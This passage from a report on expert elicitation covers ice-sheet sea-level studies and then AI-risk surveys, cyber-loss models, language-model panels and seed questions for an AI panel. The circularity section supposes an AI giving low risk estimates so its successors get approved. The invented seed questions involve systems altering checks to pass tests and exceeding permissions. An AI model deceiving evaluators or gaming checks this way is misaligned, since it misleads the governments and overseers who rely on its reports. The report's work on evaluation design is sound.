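West Antarctica's quantiles were 0.19, 1.56 and 16.94 mm a year, which puts the curve's minimum, τ, at about 0.06 mm a year. The curve therefore rules out West Antarctica gaining ice in 2100, although nobody had asked the experts for a minimum. With exact fits for all three ice sheets, the median total stayed at 29 cm but the 95% quantile rose from 84 to 117 cm. Setting τ to −3 for each ice sheet instead lowered the 95% quantile to 70 cm.

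De Vries and van de Wal also objected that the weighted result hid how much the experts disagreed. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the weighted upper estimates were far above most individual answers because a few experts with very high estimates had received high weights. Their own method treated all experts equally and gave a 95% quantile of 53 cm.

The reply, *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016), made a strong case against the 53 cm figure. The alternative method seemed to amount to averaging the experts' quantiles, which had performed badly in the 33 professional studies described earlier. The reply also corrected the critics' belief that the experts' ratings of their own expertise had affected the weights. Its argument about the curve was weaker. The software had chosen the curve's position without anyone setting τ by hand,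 but that doesn't make the position part of the experts' judgment.

In *Response to commentary*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight. They also reported that they could not reproduce the combined figures from the published answers and weights. They had expected equal weighting to be a simple average of the experts' quantiles, whereas the classical model averages whole distributions, which may explain at least part of the mismatch. Since even two specialists could not rework the result from the published tables, a panel on AI training should publish its calculations as well as its answers.

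### The 2018 workshops

A second study corrected several of these problems. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) held two-day workshops in Washington and near London with 22 experts in all, who answered 16 seed questions. The experts estimated the effects of snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, at four dates up to 2300. They made these estimates for two fixed temperature paths, on which warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Because the temperatures were fixed, experts who disagreed about the climate could still answer the same question about ice.

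| Warming | Year | Median | 83% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 2100 | 26 cm | 53 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 2100 | 51 cm | 112 cm | 178 cm |
| 2 °C | 2200 | 72 cm | 149 cm | 231 cm |
| 5 °C | 2200 | 130 cm | 251 cm | 750 cm |

These figures cover only the rise from ice sheets, measured from 2000. After adding other sources, such as mountain glaciers and the expansion of seawater as it warms, Bamber and colleagues put total sea-level rise by 2100 under 5 °C of warming at 1.1 metres, with a 95% quantile of 2.4 metres.

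They also asked the experts how likely extremes were to happen together, such as the chance that surface melting in Greenland exceeds its 95% quantile if the flow of ice there does. If the two are independent, the chance is 5%, but a common cause such as severe Arctic warming could make it much higher. For 2300 with 5 °C of warming, the three ice sheets' separate 95% quantiles add up to about 12.1 metres, which would be the 95% quantile for the total only if the ice sheets always reached their extremes together. The total's 95% quantile was 9.7 metres with the dependence the experts described and 8.2 metres with independent ice sheets.

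A panel on AI could not simply multiply the failure rates of several safeguards if one kind of deception might defeat them all. The same problem arises with reactor pumps that share a cause of failure.

Despite the careful preparation, some experts misread the questions. One in London understood the three processes differently, and one in Washington misread the baseline. The analysts excluded both experts' answers. Four others had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice already below the floating level, which does not raise the sea when it melts. One of these four had a large weight, so the analysts used a computer model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures. The correction was sensible, and the study's supplement describes it, so critics can challenge it. The ambiguity emerged only at the second workshop, which suggests a trial run with a few outside specialists would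 have been worthwhile.

### How much the upper estimate depends on a few experts

Of the 20 experts whose answers the analysts kept, 12 had calibration scores below 0.01 and received no weight. Two of the remaining eight together received 58% of the weight. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have given weight only to those two. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower cut-off of 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented, and this barely reduced the combined score.

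The choice greatly affected the later upper estimates. The table shows the results for 5 °C of warming, before the analysts added the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010 (about 8 cm by 2100 and 15 cm by 2200).

| Experts and weights | Median, 2100 | 95% quantile, 2100 | 95% quantile, 2200 | East Antarctica alone, 95% quantile, 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring cut-off, two experts | 48 cm | 157 cm | 505 cm | 45 cm |
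| Eight experts, performance weights | 43 cm | 170 cm | 735 cm | 398 cm |
| Eight experts, equal weights | 46 cm | 179 cm | 844 cm | 517 cm |

The figures for 2100 are fairly stable, but for 2200 the upper estimate for East Antarctica is almost nine times as high with eight experts as with two. The published warning of a possible 7.5 metres by 2200 therefore depends heavily on the other six experts, who together held 42% of the weight. They may well be right, since good calibration on 16 seed questions is weak evidence of who best understands an unprecedented collapse. But a planner who sees only the 7.5 metres cannot tell that the two best-calibrated experts considered such a collapse much less likely.

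Bamber and colleagues tested how much the result changed when they removed one expert or one seed question at a time, and called the scores very robust. They measured the change in the experts' distributions with relative information, which the classical model also uses for its information score. This measure is insensitive to the tails, as Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) note in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, so the test could miss a large change in the 95% quantile. An AI panel should repeat the calculation without each expert in turn and publish how the probability of catastrophe changes.

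Excluding the low scorers seems to have made the forecast less alarming. When the analysts ignored dependence and gave all 20 experts equal weight, the median for 2100 was 81 cm and the 95% quantile was 177 cm. With the best-scoring cut-off, the figures were 51 and 130 cm. In 2013, by contrast, the critics complained that the weights had favoured people with extreme estimates. Performance weighting has no built-in tendency towards caution or optimism, so governments cannot know beforehand whether it will raise or lower the forecast.

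### How the IPCC used the results

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had given a much lower upper estimate than the elicited experts. Its 2013 report put the ice sheets' likely contribution to sea level rise by 2100 at 6 to 35 cm under very high emissions. Bamber and colleagues' equivalent range, adjusted for temperature, reached 94 cm.

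The IPCC's next report, in 2021, gave two ranges for total sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The main range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with medium confidence. The second also drew on the 2018 elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and it raised the upper end to 1.60 metres, with low confidence. The report's summary added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The second range spans the results of the different methods, so the elicitation could widen it, but it does not give a single probability that the sea will rise by more than, say, 1.5 metres.

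The IPCC describes uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence levels run from very low to very high and reflect the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree, so a low-confidence finding can still be probable.

Teams of authors choose these words through discussion and several rounds of outside review. They don't normally record each author's probability or test the authors on seed questions, so an outsider can follow their reasoning but cannot recalculate the result. The elicitation's result is easier to recalculate, but outsiders learn less about why the experts chose their numbers. The 2018 experts did fill in a separate questionnaire about their reasons, and Bamber and colleagues (2022) later traced which processes drove the uncertainty.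 For the 22nd century under 5 °C of warming, the main source was the flow of ice in East Antarctica, which makes it an obvious subject for further research.

The "likely" range can also leave out much of the danger. Such a range typically ends at the 83% quantile, which is 2.5 metres in the 2018 results for 2200 under 5 °C of warming, but the 95% quantile is three times as high. For AI, a finding that catastrophe is "very unlikely" would be little use to governments with a 1% limit, because on the IPCC's scale the term covers any probability up to 10%. A panel that reports a probability of 0.8% with low confidence would also need a rule, written beforehand, on whether training may resume.

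### Probability ranges for tipping points

Some experts may be unable to give a single probability honestly. In a 2009 study by Elmar Kriegler and colleagues, 43 scientists gave a lower and an upper probability for each of five climate tipping points, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The researchers combined the answers cautiously and concluded that the chance of triggering at least one of the five was at least 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4 °C above its temperature in 2000, and at least 56% if it warmed by more than 4 °C.

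A lower bound on the chance that at least one of several events occurs depends on how the analyst assumes the events are related. If one event has at least a 10% chance and another at least a 20% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is at least 20%, however they are related. If they are independent, it is at least 28%.

Supporters of ranges argue that experts often know too little to justify a precise distribution. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who think expert knowledge about sea level is compatible with too many different distributions for any one to represent it. Similarly, *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* found that the projected Antarctic contribution, particularly its extremes, depended considerably on which distribution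 analysts used to interpret the experts' quantiles.

But ranges are harder to score and harder to use in a decision. An expert who answers "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. If an AI panel's range is 0.5% to 5% and governments tolerate 1%, they need to decide in advance which end counts. Using the upper end is more cautious, but it lets anyone prolong the halt by claiming enough uncertainty.

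### Stability and early checks

Bamber and Aspinall's two rounds directly test whether expert judgments are stable, because the same people answered the same questions two years apart without looking back at their earlier answers. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.988, which Bamber and Aspinall took as evidence of robustness. But a correlation can stay close to 1 even if every estimate rises by half. For West Antarctica, the experts' median rate barely changed, while their upper estimate rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year.

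Estimates changed more over the next six years. At 3.5 °C, halfway between the two warming paths, the 2018 results imply a median of roughly 39 cm by 2100 and a 95% quantile of 130 cm, compared with 29 and 84 cm in the 2013 study. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions differed. Bamber and colleagues suggest that the experts had become less certain as they learned about new ways for ice to collapse, an effect researchers call "negative learning". Estimates changed less in surveys by Benjamin Horton and colleagues, who asked about total sea level and weighted all experts equally. For very high emissions, their likely range for 2100 went from 0.7–1.2 metres in 2014 to 0.63–1.32 metres in 2020.

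More recent evidence is mixed. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that runaway cliff collapse was unlikely there this century. The experts might lower some of their highest estimates if they answered again. But Chris Stokes and colleagues concluded in a 2025 review that even 1.5 °C of warming is probably too much for the ice sheets and could eventually raise sea level by several metres.

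The 2018 panel's estimates for 2050 can be checked sooner. With 2 °C of warming, the median was 10 cm since 2000, and the middle two-thirds of the distribution ran from 5 to 18 cm. Satellite records compiled by Inès Otosaka and colleagues show that the ice sheets added about 2 cm to sea level between 1992 and 2020, and about 1 mm a year towards the end of that period. At that rate, the total by 2050 would be about 5 cm, at the bottom of the middle range. Reaching the median would take an average of about 2.6 mm a year from 2020. It is too early to say whether the panel overestimated the loss, because most glaciologists expect it to speed up.

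A few years of measurements can also mislead. Researchers at Tongji University reported in 2025 that Antarctica had gained ice between 2021 and 2023 because of unusually heavy snowfall. An accurate total doesn't prove that the forecasters understood the process, either. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of sea-level rise with what happened over the next 30 years. The projection was about 8 cm, close to the actual 9 cm, but it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 cm, so errors elsewhere must have partly offset this.

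By 2050 it should be clearer whether the panel's median was reasonable, though perhaps not whether its extremes were. Garner and colleagues compiled a database of sea-level projections and found that studies agree much more about 2050 than about 2100, because possible ice-sheet collapses matter mostly later. Even in 2100, a single outcome will be weak evidence about a 5% tail. For 5 °C of warming, the panel gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 178 cm. A smaller rise would fit that estimate, but it would also be unsurprising if the true chance had been 1% or 20%.

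## Expert elicitation on AI risk so far

The ice-sheet analysts of 2018 could test their experts on 16 seed questions. Researchers have begun to ask experts for probabilities about AI as well, but none of the main studies so far weighted its human experts by their answers to seed questions or asked when halted training may resume. They mostly used versions of the Delphi method and counted every expert equally.

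### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In autumn 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that 214 of them (79%) finished all three rounds.

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on other participants' recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants presumably came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and nobody can calculate a response rate for those channels. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do.

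Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

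Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The table shows some of the highest figures. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
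|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it may be from the truth.

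The numbers are high partly because "catastrophe" covers so much. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible on the same scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is much less severe than the death threshold, since US agencies typically value a statistical life at a little over $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. An expert who expects one very expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same answer as an expert who expects a million deaths. The scale also leaves out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because after a pilot the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the level below ending at $10 billion.

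Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The headline on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits these caveats and states that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The website and the paper both add that many risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable, which gives the 10% level more weight than the footnote supports.

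Nobody can work out the overall risk from these figures, because the categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon fits at least two of them) and a common cause could set off several at once. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers didn't ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

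### Disagreement after three rounds

After the last round, most experts expected roughly "substantial" harm, the middle level, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

An average can hide disagreement among experts. The roughly 120 experts who said they knew about dangerous capabilities gave an average answer of 21.5%. That could mean that nearly everyone answered about 20%, or that 24 answered 90% and the other 96 about 4%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check how the answers were spread, which many Delphi studies don't allow.

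The comments on misalignment suggest that the experts were partly answering different questions. Some expected AI systems to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030 and doubted that current safeguards would do much. Others thought the risk could hardly arise because AI has no goals of its own. If safeguards failed a test, an expert who had given a low estimate because they trusted the safeguards might raise it, but one who thinks AI has no goals probably wouldn't. A panel on AI training would therefore need to know why its experts gave low estimates.

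The researchers set no consensus rule for the probabilities because they wanted to preserve the spread. They did define consensus for the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, which experts answered on five-point scales. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median. According to the main text, more than 60% also had to fall exactly on the median, but the supplement gives that figure as 50%. This is probably a slip and may not affect the main findings, though a similar slip in a readiness determination could decide the result.

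The two scenarios are also too vague to support a judgment about when to resume training. The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they feared that details would anchor the experts, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore does not show the effect of any particular safeguard. Neither scenario includes a halt or a change in a training limit. Saeri and colleagues mention moratoria only in passing, as one possible response to a risk that cannot be mitigated.

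### From a test score to a yearly loss

The research organisation SaferAI asked a narrower question: if an AI system can solve test problems of a given difficulty, how much more damage will cybercriminals do with it? In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published models of nine kinds of attack. The analysts built each one in roughly the same way:

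1. They estimated the damage in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and an expert's review.
2. They took a benchmark of cybersecurity problems and ranked its tasks by difficulty. For one benchmark, they used the time that the fastest human team had needed for each task.
3. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they asked the estimators to suppose that attackers had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder.
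4. The estimators judged how such a system would change each factor in the model.
5. The analysts combined the factors into an expected yearly loss.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $600,000, the expected loss more than triples to about $173 million, though no single factor has risen by more than 60%. Because the factors are multiplied, small disagreements about each one can also produce a large disagreement about the total.

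This approach could suit decisions about resuming training because the experts give estimates for AI systems that don't exist yet. Governments could test a new system, find the hardest task it solves and look up the experts' existing estimate. In the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest using the estimates to set risk thresholds. They hope to extend the method to loss of control over AI systems, but have mainly tested it on cyberattacks. The method also stops working once a system solves every task, since the benchmark can't distinguish that system from a much stronger one.

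Eliciting expert estimates of AI risk takes a lot of work. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion between its two rounds. The experts worked on a model of ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates per round, with a range and a written reason for each. One such model can take up to a month of part-time work, so human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of SaferAI's nine models.

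### How far the cyber experts differed

The nine experts agreed much more closely on probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack would succeed, than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage. For quantities, their estimates also varied more when the task was harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The experts also had less evidence to draw on when they imagined more capable systems.

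Some answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline level, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as if a more capable system would be no more useful to an attacker. On a panel of nine, one such mistake can noticeably affect the result.

SaferAI's analysts had no true values to score the experts against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts apparently took account of being outliers and others hardly did. As Murray and colleagues point out, this does not measure calibration, because the whole group may be wrong. An expert who alone understood the problem, and was rightly confident, would score badly.

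The experts practiced on simple calibration exercises. The analysts then combined the final answers in an equal-weighted linear pool. Each simulation run took all its answers from one expert, which kept that expert's view of the problem intact. The resulting distribution had such a long upper tail that the mean increase in losses was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, so the choice between mean and median would matter here too.

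Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. But the experts gave ranges for average losses rather than for rare disasters, which probably makes the estimates too low. No data connect test scores to real attacks, so that link rests entirely on judgment. Still, as with Montserrat's event trees, a critic can say which link is wrong. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, the analysts will have to revise it.

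### Language models as panellists

For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's.

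The language model was also less consistent. It sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, although the instructions described that system as able to solve all the easier tasks too. For two kinds of attack, its expected loss was lower with the AI systems of October 2025 than with no AI. This was partly because its ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. The estimates from Livermore's seismic experts had the opposite problem, with high values raising the mean.

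Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested such panels on questions with known answers. They took published tables of AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. The hidden scores work much like seed questions, though Lorenz and Fritz used them to test the method rather than to weight the panellists.

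With the two strongest language models, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for someone who always guessed the average of the other scores. This is impressive, but several details make it less so:

- On one benchmark, much of the correlation came from knowing that some types of task are harder than others. Within a single type, it was only about 0.71.
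- The panellists were overconfident or at least imprecise about their uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.
- Each panel answered only once, so these tests can't show whether Delphi feedback helps. SaferAI found that further rounds did not improve its language model's estimates.
- On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. A panel on resuming training would always be in that position.

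Lorenz and Fritz also checked whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. The test tends to produce negative correlations even when people are only guessing, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, and anyone who guesses near that average will guess slightly too low when the hidden score is high. Most of the improvement came from revealing the systems' names. The panels therefore seem to have relied on what the language models had already learned about those systems, and they would know much less about a system that nobody had trained yet.

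The simulated panels also agreed with human experts on most questions in two earlier studies of cyberattacks and in the 2018 elicitation on ice sheets. They differed most on distant dates and on quantities with no upper limit. In SaferAI's ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed when they reworded the question and reran the panel. That is useful, but they reworded it after seeing the disagreement, and agreement is weak evidence if an organiser may keep clarifying questions until two panels agree.

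The ice-sheet comparison has a different weakness. The study appeared in 2019, well before developers trained these language models, so the models may have read the human experts' predictions and matched them from memory. Lorenz and Fritz think memory can't explain the match, because the projections run to 2300. But a model can remember a published prediction for 2300 without knowing how high the sea will be then.

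### The circularity problem

Using language models to help decide whether developers may build stronger ones is circular, because anyone who doubts that an AI system is trustworthy has the same reason to doubt its estimate of AI risk. A system with aims of its own might give low estimates so that governments would allow its successors, and seed questions might not catch this, just as they might not catch a dishonest human expert. Neither study found evidence of such behaviour. SaferAI's language model did estimate a smaller increase in losses than the human experts did, but the humans may have been wrong.

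There is also a more ordinary circularity, because language models learn from text that includes experts' published opinions on AI risk. When the models agree with human experts, they may partly be repeating them. Five simulated experts produced by one model also share that model's errors. SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones, which could mean that they had converged on a better answer, but could equally mean that they were barely independent of each other.

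Supporters can reply that human panels have some of these problems too, and that a simulated panel is much easier to audit. An outsider can remove a piece of evidence, rerun the panel and see how the answer changes, which is impossible with a human expert who still remembers the evidence. The organisers could use older systems from several developers and publish the exact instructions. This would only reduce the problem, because the older systems learned from much the same text.

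A safer use would be to run panels simulated with language models before the human panel meets. If the simulated answers reflect two different readings of a question, the organisers can fix the wording before any expert answers it. This would not require trusting the models' probabilities.

### Can anyone list the ways AI could fail?

Some of the people who build these risk models also criticize them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that Murray co-authored and that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why methods from nuclear safety fit AI poorly. An engineer can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail. This is harder for general-purpose AI systems, because they work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that conceal the error. A risk model built from a list of known failures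 in effect gives every unlisted failure a probability of zero.

Jackson and colleagues add that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists for the many linked probabilities in such models. They also find no agreement on good practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. The review lists questions about which risks to cover, how to elicit estimates, how to validate a model and who should maintain it, but deliberately leaves them unanswered.

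An incomplete model can still justify continuing a halt. Suppose governments tolerate a 1% risk and the panel puts the combined risk from the listed scenarios at 1.5%. If that estimate is sound, adding the missing scenarios can only raise it, so training should not resume. If the listed scenarios come to 0.3%, governments have learned much less, because the missing ones might account for more than the remaining 0.7%. Governments could ask the panel for a separate estimate of the risk from everything not on the list. Experts would have very little basis for that number, but recording it would let governments see how much the verdict depended on it.

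Other researchers have tried to make the list more complete. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from an AI system's abilities and the settings it can act in, rather than from past failures. Assessors trace how each ability might lead to harm and work backwards from each harm. They document their assumptions and give the risk as a broad band. This better reflects the limits of what anyone knows, but a band that spans a factor of ten could easily include the governments' limit.

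### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another co-author of that review, thinks that asking for a probability is often a mistake. He begins his argument in the policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He then asks for the chance of rolling a star.

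If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. Lohn calls the evidence for a star the Belief, which is 1/6 because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones could have a star. The gap between the two measures your ignorance of what is on the die, which is different from the randomness of the roll. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, and that a single probability conceals it.

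An expert could instead divide 100% among three answers: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the second from 100%. Lohn shows that two experts who both give a probability of 25% may mean very different things:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
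|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Ignorant expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Two experts can both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% because each finds the evidence for it a third as strong as the evidence against it, even if one of them has almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask not only how likely a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

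The main objection is that governments would still need a rule for choosing between Belief and Plausibility. With a limit of 1%, the ignorant expert's Belief would allow training to resume, but the Plausibility would forbid it. Governments would need a similar rule for the probability ranges for climate tipping points. The answers are also harder to check. Seed questions can test whether an expert's probabilities are well calibrated, but there is no equally simple test of a claim to be 99.6% ignorant.

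Combining experts' answers can also give misleading results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine such judgments, discards everything on which the doctors conflict, so a tumour becomes certain. Experts on AI catastrophe may disagree almost as completely as the two doctors.

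A panel could ask experts for a probability to use in the decision rule, and also ask how much they don't know, to judge whether waiting is worthwhile. New evidence would probably do little to change a confident expert's estimate, but it could move the estimate of an expert who admits knowing little close to 0% or 100%. If most of the panel said they knew little, governments would probably learn more from research during the halt than from asking the same people again.

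## Finding test questions for experts on AI safety

To use the classical model for AI, analysts would need about 15 seed questions that experts can answer only by judgment and whose true answers become known in time to score the panel. Few such questions exist already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. It adds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. But companies and government institutes test AI systems constantly and don't publish all the results, so analysts could probably collect enough seed questions. It is harder to show that an expert who does well on them knows anything about the risk of a catastrophe.

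### Where the questions could come from

The quickest source of test questions is a finished but unpublished evaluation, because the experts can't look up the answer and the analyst can score them the same day. In a close precedent from 2025, Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues scored the answers to 12 questions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles.

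The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an organiser's account that METR (2026) published. Its twelve questions are nearly enough for a panel, but they all concerned the same novices and the same language models. If these novices were unusually slow learners, an expert could miss most of the 12 for that one reason, so a panel would need test questions from several evaluations. The analyst should also draw the questions at random from a full list of results, because a developer that chose which results to hand over could favour experts who trust its systems.

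Held-out tests, whose makers keep the tasks secret so that no system can train on them, could supply many more seed questions. An institute could run a system on thousands of tasks and count how often it cheats or exceeds its permissions, which is close to what a panel would worry about. The experts need to see the instructions in full, because the rate may depend heavily on small details in them. The analyst should also avoid asking about very rare behaviour. If 5,000 runs produce no cases, the analyst can't tell whether an expert who expected one in 100,000 was more accurate than one who expected one in a million.

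Red-team results depend on the testers who attack a system's safeguards as well as on the system. In the trial that Finke describes, testers failed in 3,000 hours of attempts, but members of the public succeeded within five days. A seed question therefore has to specify the number of testers, their hours and their pay. It should ask how many weaknesses they find by a deadline. If it asked how long the first success takes and nobody succeeded, the analyst would have no true value to score the experts' answers against.

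Incident counts come from real use, but Jackson and colleagues warn that reporting is selective and that common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. An expert might score well just by predicting what journalists will cover. A question's wording can also exclude an event that many people would expect to count. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. A developer's complete logs, marked by outside auditors, would be a better source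 of test questions than a public database.

Analysts could also commission repeats of published safety studies and ask panellists to predict how large each effect will be the second time. Panellists will have to judge many such studies, so this tests a skill they need. Researchers in other fields seem to have this skill to some degree. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that psychologists trading in a prediction market had correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of 41 replications. The original AI system must still be available, though, because a repeat on a newer system is a different experiment.

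Held-out tests and unpublished trials look like the best main sources, with some seeds from real use as a check.

### Four sample seeds

The systems and numbers here are invented. For each question, an expert would give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in the unit shown.

| Seed question | Unit |
|---|---|
| An institute has finished a trial in which 300 novices, helped by system A, had eight weeks to complete three listed laboratory tasks. How many completed all three? | Percentage of novices |
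| System B will attempt 20,000 unpublished programming tasks, each of which it could appear to pass by altering the checks. How often will it alter them, under the attached marking rules? | Runs per 1,000 |
| Fifty testers, each paid for 40 hours, will attack system C's safeguards. How many different working bypasses will the named judges confirm from that work? | Number of bypasses |
| In tests, system D exceeded its permissions in 12 of every 10,000 tasks. How often did it do so in 100,000 randomly chosen tasks from real use in March 2027, under the same marking rules? | Tasks per 10,000 |

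An expert might answer 2, 8 and 30 to the question about system D. This expert expects somewhat less misbehaviour in real use than in tests, but sees a 5% chance that the rate in real use is at least two and a half times the rate in tests.

Experts also need to know the sample size, because chance affects the results used as true values. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of the people with language models (about four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (about five). Even if each person with a language model had a 10% chance of completing all three, a group that size would produce four or fewer successes about 11% of the time.

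### How forecasters have done

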